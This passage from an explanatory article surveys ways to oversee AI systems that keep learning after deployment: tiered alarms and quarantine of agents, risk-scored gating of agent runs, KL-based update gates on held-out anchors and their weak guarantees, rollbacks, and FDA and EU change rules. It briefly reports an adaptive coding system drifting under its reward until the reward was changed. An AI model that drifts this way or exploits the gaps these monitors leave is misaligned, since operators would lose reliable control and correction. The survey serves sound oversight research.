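An alarm can lead to anything from a quick look at the logs to taking the system out of service. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two levels. A reading between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold sends a sample of the agent's recent reasoning to a human reviewer while the agent keeps working. The agent is quarantined if the reading is higher, or if nobody resolves a lower-level alarm in time (two days for the riskiest agents). Most false alarms therefore lead to a review without interrupting the agent.

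After an alarm, the operator of an adaptive system can pause learning without stopping the service. Users keep the current version while testers re-evaluate it, and it does not change during testing. If the evaluation goes well, the operator resumes learning and adds the update that caused the alarm to the history of accepted updates.

The operator can also intervene in single runs. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give every step of an agent's run a risk score, combine the scores, and let the run continue only if the total stays below a threshold. Otherwise the agent searches again, uses a safer tool, abstains or hands the case to a person. They choose the highest threshold for which

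(1 + number of accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α

over n past runs. With 199 past runs and α = 5%, the rule may have let through at most nine failures. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the past ones, and Opoku and Banahene list new tool-use habits among the things that can break it. An adaptive agent would need fresh calibration runs as it learned.

### Gating an update on its worst probe

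An update gate acts before the new version reaches anyone. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, a preprint, propose a gate called Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation. The anchors are probe inputs that the operator sets aside before training, so the update can't learn from them directly. Any training method may propose the new weights θ̂. The gate then considers versions on the straight line between the current weights θ and the proposed ones:

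θ(α) = (1 − α)θ + αθ̂

An α of 0 rejects the update, 1 accepts it in full, and anything in between shrinks it. For each α from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the gate calculates the forward KL from the current policy on every anchor and records the highest value. It then adopts the largest α whose highest value stays within a limit ε. The calculation uses the probabilities from both policies and doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

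The toy recommender shows the procedure. Its proposed update raises w1 from 1 to 2, and its three readers can serve as anchors.

| α | KL, sport reader | KL, half and half | KL, politics reader | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| 0.80 | 0.055 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.038 |

With a budget of 0.05, the gate stops at α = 0.75, so w1 rises only to 1.75. A gate that used the average would accept the whole update.

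The word "certified" refers to a bound that extends the check beyond the anchors. In every protected situation, including untested ones, the KL is at most

ε + Lρ

under two assumptions. The first is coverage, which requires an anchor within a distance ρ of every protected situation, measured between their representations. The second is regularity, which requires the KL to change by at most L per unit of that distance. The proof takes one step. The nearest anchor has a KL of at most ε, and moving from there to the new situation adds at most L times ρ.

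Both assumptions are demanding. For a policy with a single linear layer followed by a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), Ariq and Shahid derive

L ≤ (‖W0‖ + ‖W1‖)(‖W0 − W1‖·R + ‖b0 − b1‖) / (2T²)

W0 and W1 are the layer's weight matrices before and after the update, b0 and b1 are the corresponding constant terms, R is the greatest length of a representation, and T is the temperature. Suppose both matrices have spectral norm 2, their difference has norm 0.1, the constant terms don't change, and T is 1. The experiment described below uses 561 standardised features, so a typical example has length about 24. If R is 24, the formula gives an L of 4.8. To keep Lρ below 0.05, every protected situation would have to lie within about 0.01 of an anchor, whereas two random examples in that space are typically about 33 apart.

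Random sampling also needs many anchors to get coverage. If the protected situations fall into 1,000 regions and the rarest has a probability of 0.0001, it takes about 99,000 random anchors, by their formula, to be 95% sure that every region contains at least one.

Even perfect coverage gives only a loose guarantee about results. Ariq and Shahid show that if the KL is at most κ in every situation the old policy can reach, the average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most √(Hκ/2) over H steps. For κ = 0.05 and ten steps, the bound is 0.5. After two such updates, the bounds add up to 1, the full range of the reward.

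### What the gate did on sensor data

Ariq and Shahid tested the gate on smartphone motion-sensor recordings of six kinds of activity. The classifier, a linear layer on fixed features, learned from five groups of people in turn, with up to 256 anchors kept from each group for later checks. "Forgetting" is the average drop from the best accuracy reached on each group to the final accuracy. The results are averages over three runs.

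| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Accept every update, with old examples mixed into training | 93.17% | 0.85 |
| Gate with ε = 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| Gate with ε = 0.02 | 86.17% | 0.02 |
| Never update after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |

The gate eliminated forgetting, but final accuracy fell from 93.04% to 88.48%. This accuracy covers all five groups, so it already includes the effect of any forgetting. On this data, the gate prevented a loss of about one point but reduced learning by more than four points. Mixing old examples into training worked better on both measures than accepting updates without them.

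The gate probably also gets stricter over time, because the maximum tends to rise as the set of anchors grows. A single corrupted or outdated anchor could block every useful update. An operator could avoid that by using, say, the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, but would lose the guarantee that every anchor passes.

Ariq and Shahid note that they did not estimate L or ρ, so their experiment tests the check on the anchors but not the bound. They also write that an update should have to pass two tests, one for retaining old behaviour and one for usefulness on the current task, and that a gate must not block corrections to harmful behaviour. If the reference policy reveals private data in some situation, an update that stops it will have a high KL in that situation, so someone needs the authority to let the update through.

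The compute the gate needs depends on the size of the model. With 1,280 anchors and 20 values of α, the gate makes up to 25,600 comparisons, which is trivial for a linear layer. A large language model would have to process every anchor at up to 20 settings of its weights. A binary search would need only about five settings, but it is sure to find the largest acceptable α only if the KL never falls as α increases. Ariq and Shahid prove that the KL never falls for a linear layer, and note that the proof doesn't cover low-rank adapters in general.

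### Gating on the average

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, had already tried a gate on a language model. They taught a 7-billion-weight Qwen model new facts through eight low-rank updates in a row and repeated this 12 times with different facts. Before each merge, the gate tested the updated model on questions about the earlier facts. If the result exceeded a limit, the gate used a binary search to look for a smaller version of the update that passed, and rejected the update if even a tenth of it exceeded the limit.

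Three kinds of limit were compared: one on the drop in correct answers, one on the loss of confidence, and one on reverse KL, averaged over the tokens of the updated model's answers. The KL limit was 0.7 bits per token, or about 0.49 nats.

Limiting each update did not keep the total change within the same limit. The average KL divergence between successive models ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 bits per token, but after eight updates the model was 1.56 bits per token from the original, more than twice the limit for one update. Tightening the limit to 0.5 reduced the total only to 1.46. It also removed the benefit of learning, since the final model answered questions about the eight facts 2.5 percentage points less accurately than the original, compared with 1.9 points more accurately under the looser limit.

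The gate on correct answers did better. With a limit of a 7% drop, accuracy rose by 5.0 points and the total KL was 1.39, which is less drift than either KL gate produced, even though this gate does not limit KL. It shrank about half of the updates and rejected none, whereas the KL gate with the looser limit accepted most updates whole and rejected nine of 84. However, the standard error of each accuracy figure is around seven points, so chance could explain the difference in accuracy between the gates. Hoy and Celik also did not report a run without a gate, so their results don't show how much forgetting any of the gates prevented.

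They left out KL values more than five standard deviations from the median, explaining that these usually came from single tokens to which the old model gave almost no probability. Leaving them out would be risky in a safety monitor, because a token that the old model would almost never have written may be the first sign of a new and unwanted behaviour. A worst-anchor gate would keep that sign if it took the maximum over tokens as well as anchors.

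No one has yet run the two gates on the same proposed updates. Ariq and Shahid recommend this as the next experiment, because otherwise a better training method could be mistaken for a better gate.

### Rolling back

If a harmful update is already in use, the operator can restore an earlier version. A full reset replaces the current weights θ with the stored weights θ0. A soft reset moves the weights part of the way, to λθ0 + (1 − λ)θ, which is again a point on the straight line between two versions.

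Full resets did better than soft ones in Mishra's main results. With the entropy alarm, average accuracy was 44.2% after full resets and 41.7% after soft ones, barely above the 41.6% from resets at fixed intervals. However, a soft reset with λ = 0.5 reached 44.3% in a separate comparison of reset strengths, so the ranking isn't certain. A soft reset also has a practical safety disadvantage, because the mixture is a new model that nobody has tested, whereas a full reset can restore the evaluated snapshot.

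Rolling back a system involves more than restoring the weights on the serving machines. If the training software keeps a more precise master copy, the next synchronisation will bring the drift back unless the operator resets that copy too. Mishra's full reset also restores the internal state of the optimiser, which stores averages of earlier gradients. A system with an external memory may need its notes removed as well. If learning restarts on the same feedback under the same reward, the system will probably drift the same way again. When Composer stopped making edits, for example, Cursor had to change the reward.

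Other systems may have used a faulty system's output in the meantime. When one agent fails in the simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, their method also blocks the six agents that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves the other ten running. A rollback can't undo refunds an agent has paid or messages it has sent.

### What regulators ask for

Rules for medical devices come closest to dealing with systems that keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria for each change, and these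 concern the device's performance, not how much it differs from the original version.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, if the provider specified a change in advance and documented it at the first conformity assessment, the change is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

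A post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The post also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned in use, and physically separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It does not describe any of these ideas as fully developed.

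None of the three sets a numerical limit on drift. The FDA and the EU leave the limits on change to the manufacturer's or provider's plan, and the Oxford post gives neither a measure nor a value. A number alone would mean little. For example, Hoy and Celik's model would have met a limit of 0.7 bits per token on each update but exceeded the same limit on distance from the original. A usable rule would have to specify the measure, the reference snapshot, the probe inputs, how to combine the readings, and what must happen when a system exceeds the limit.
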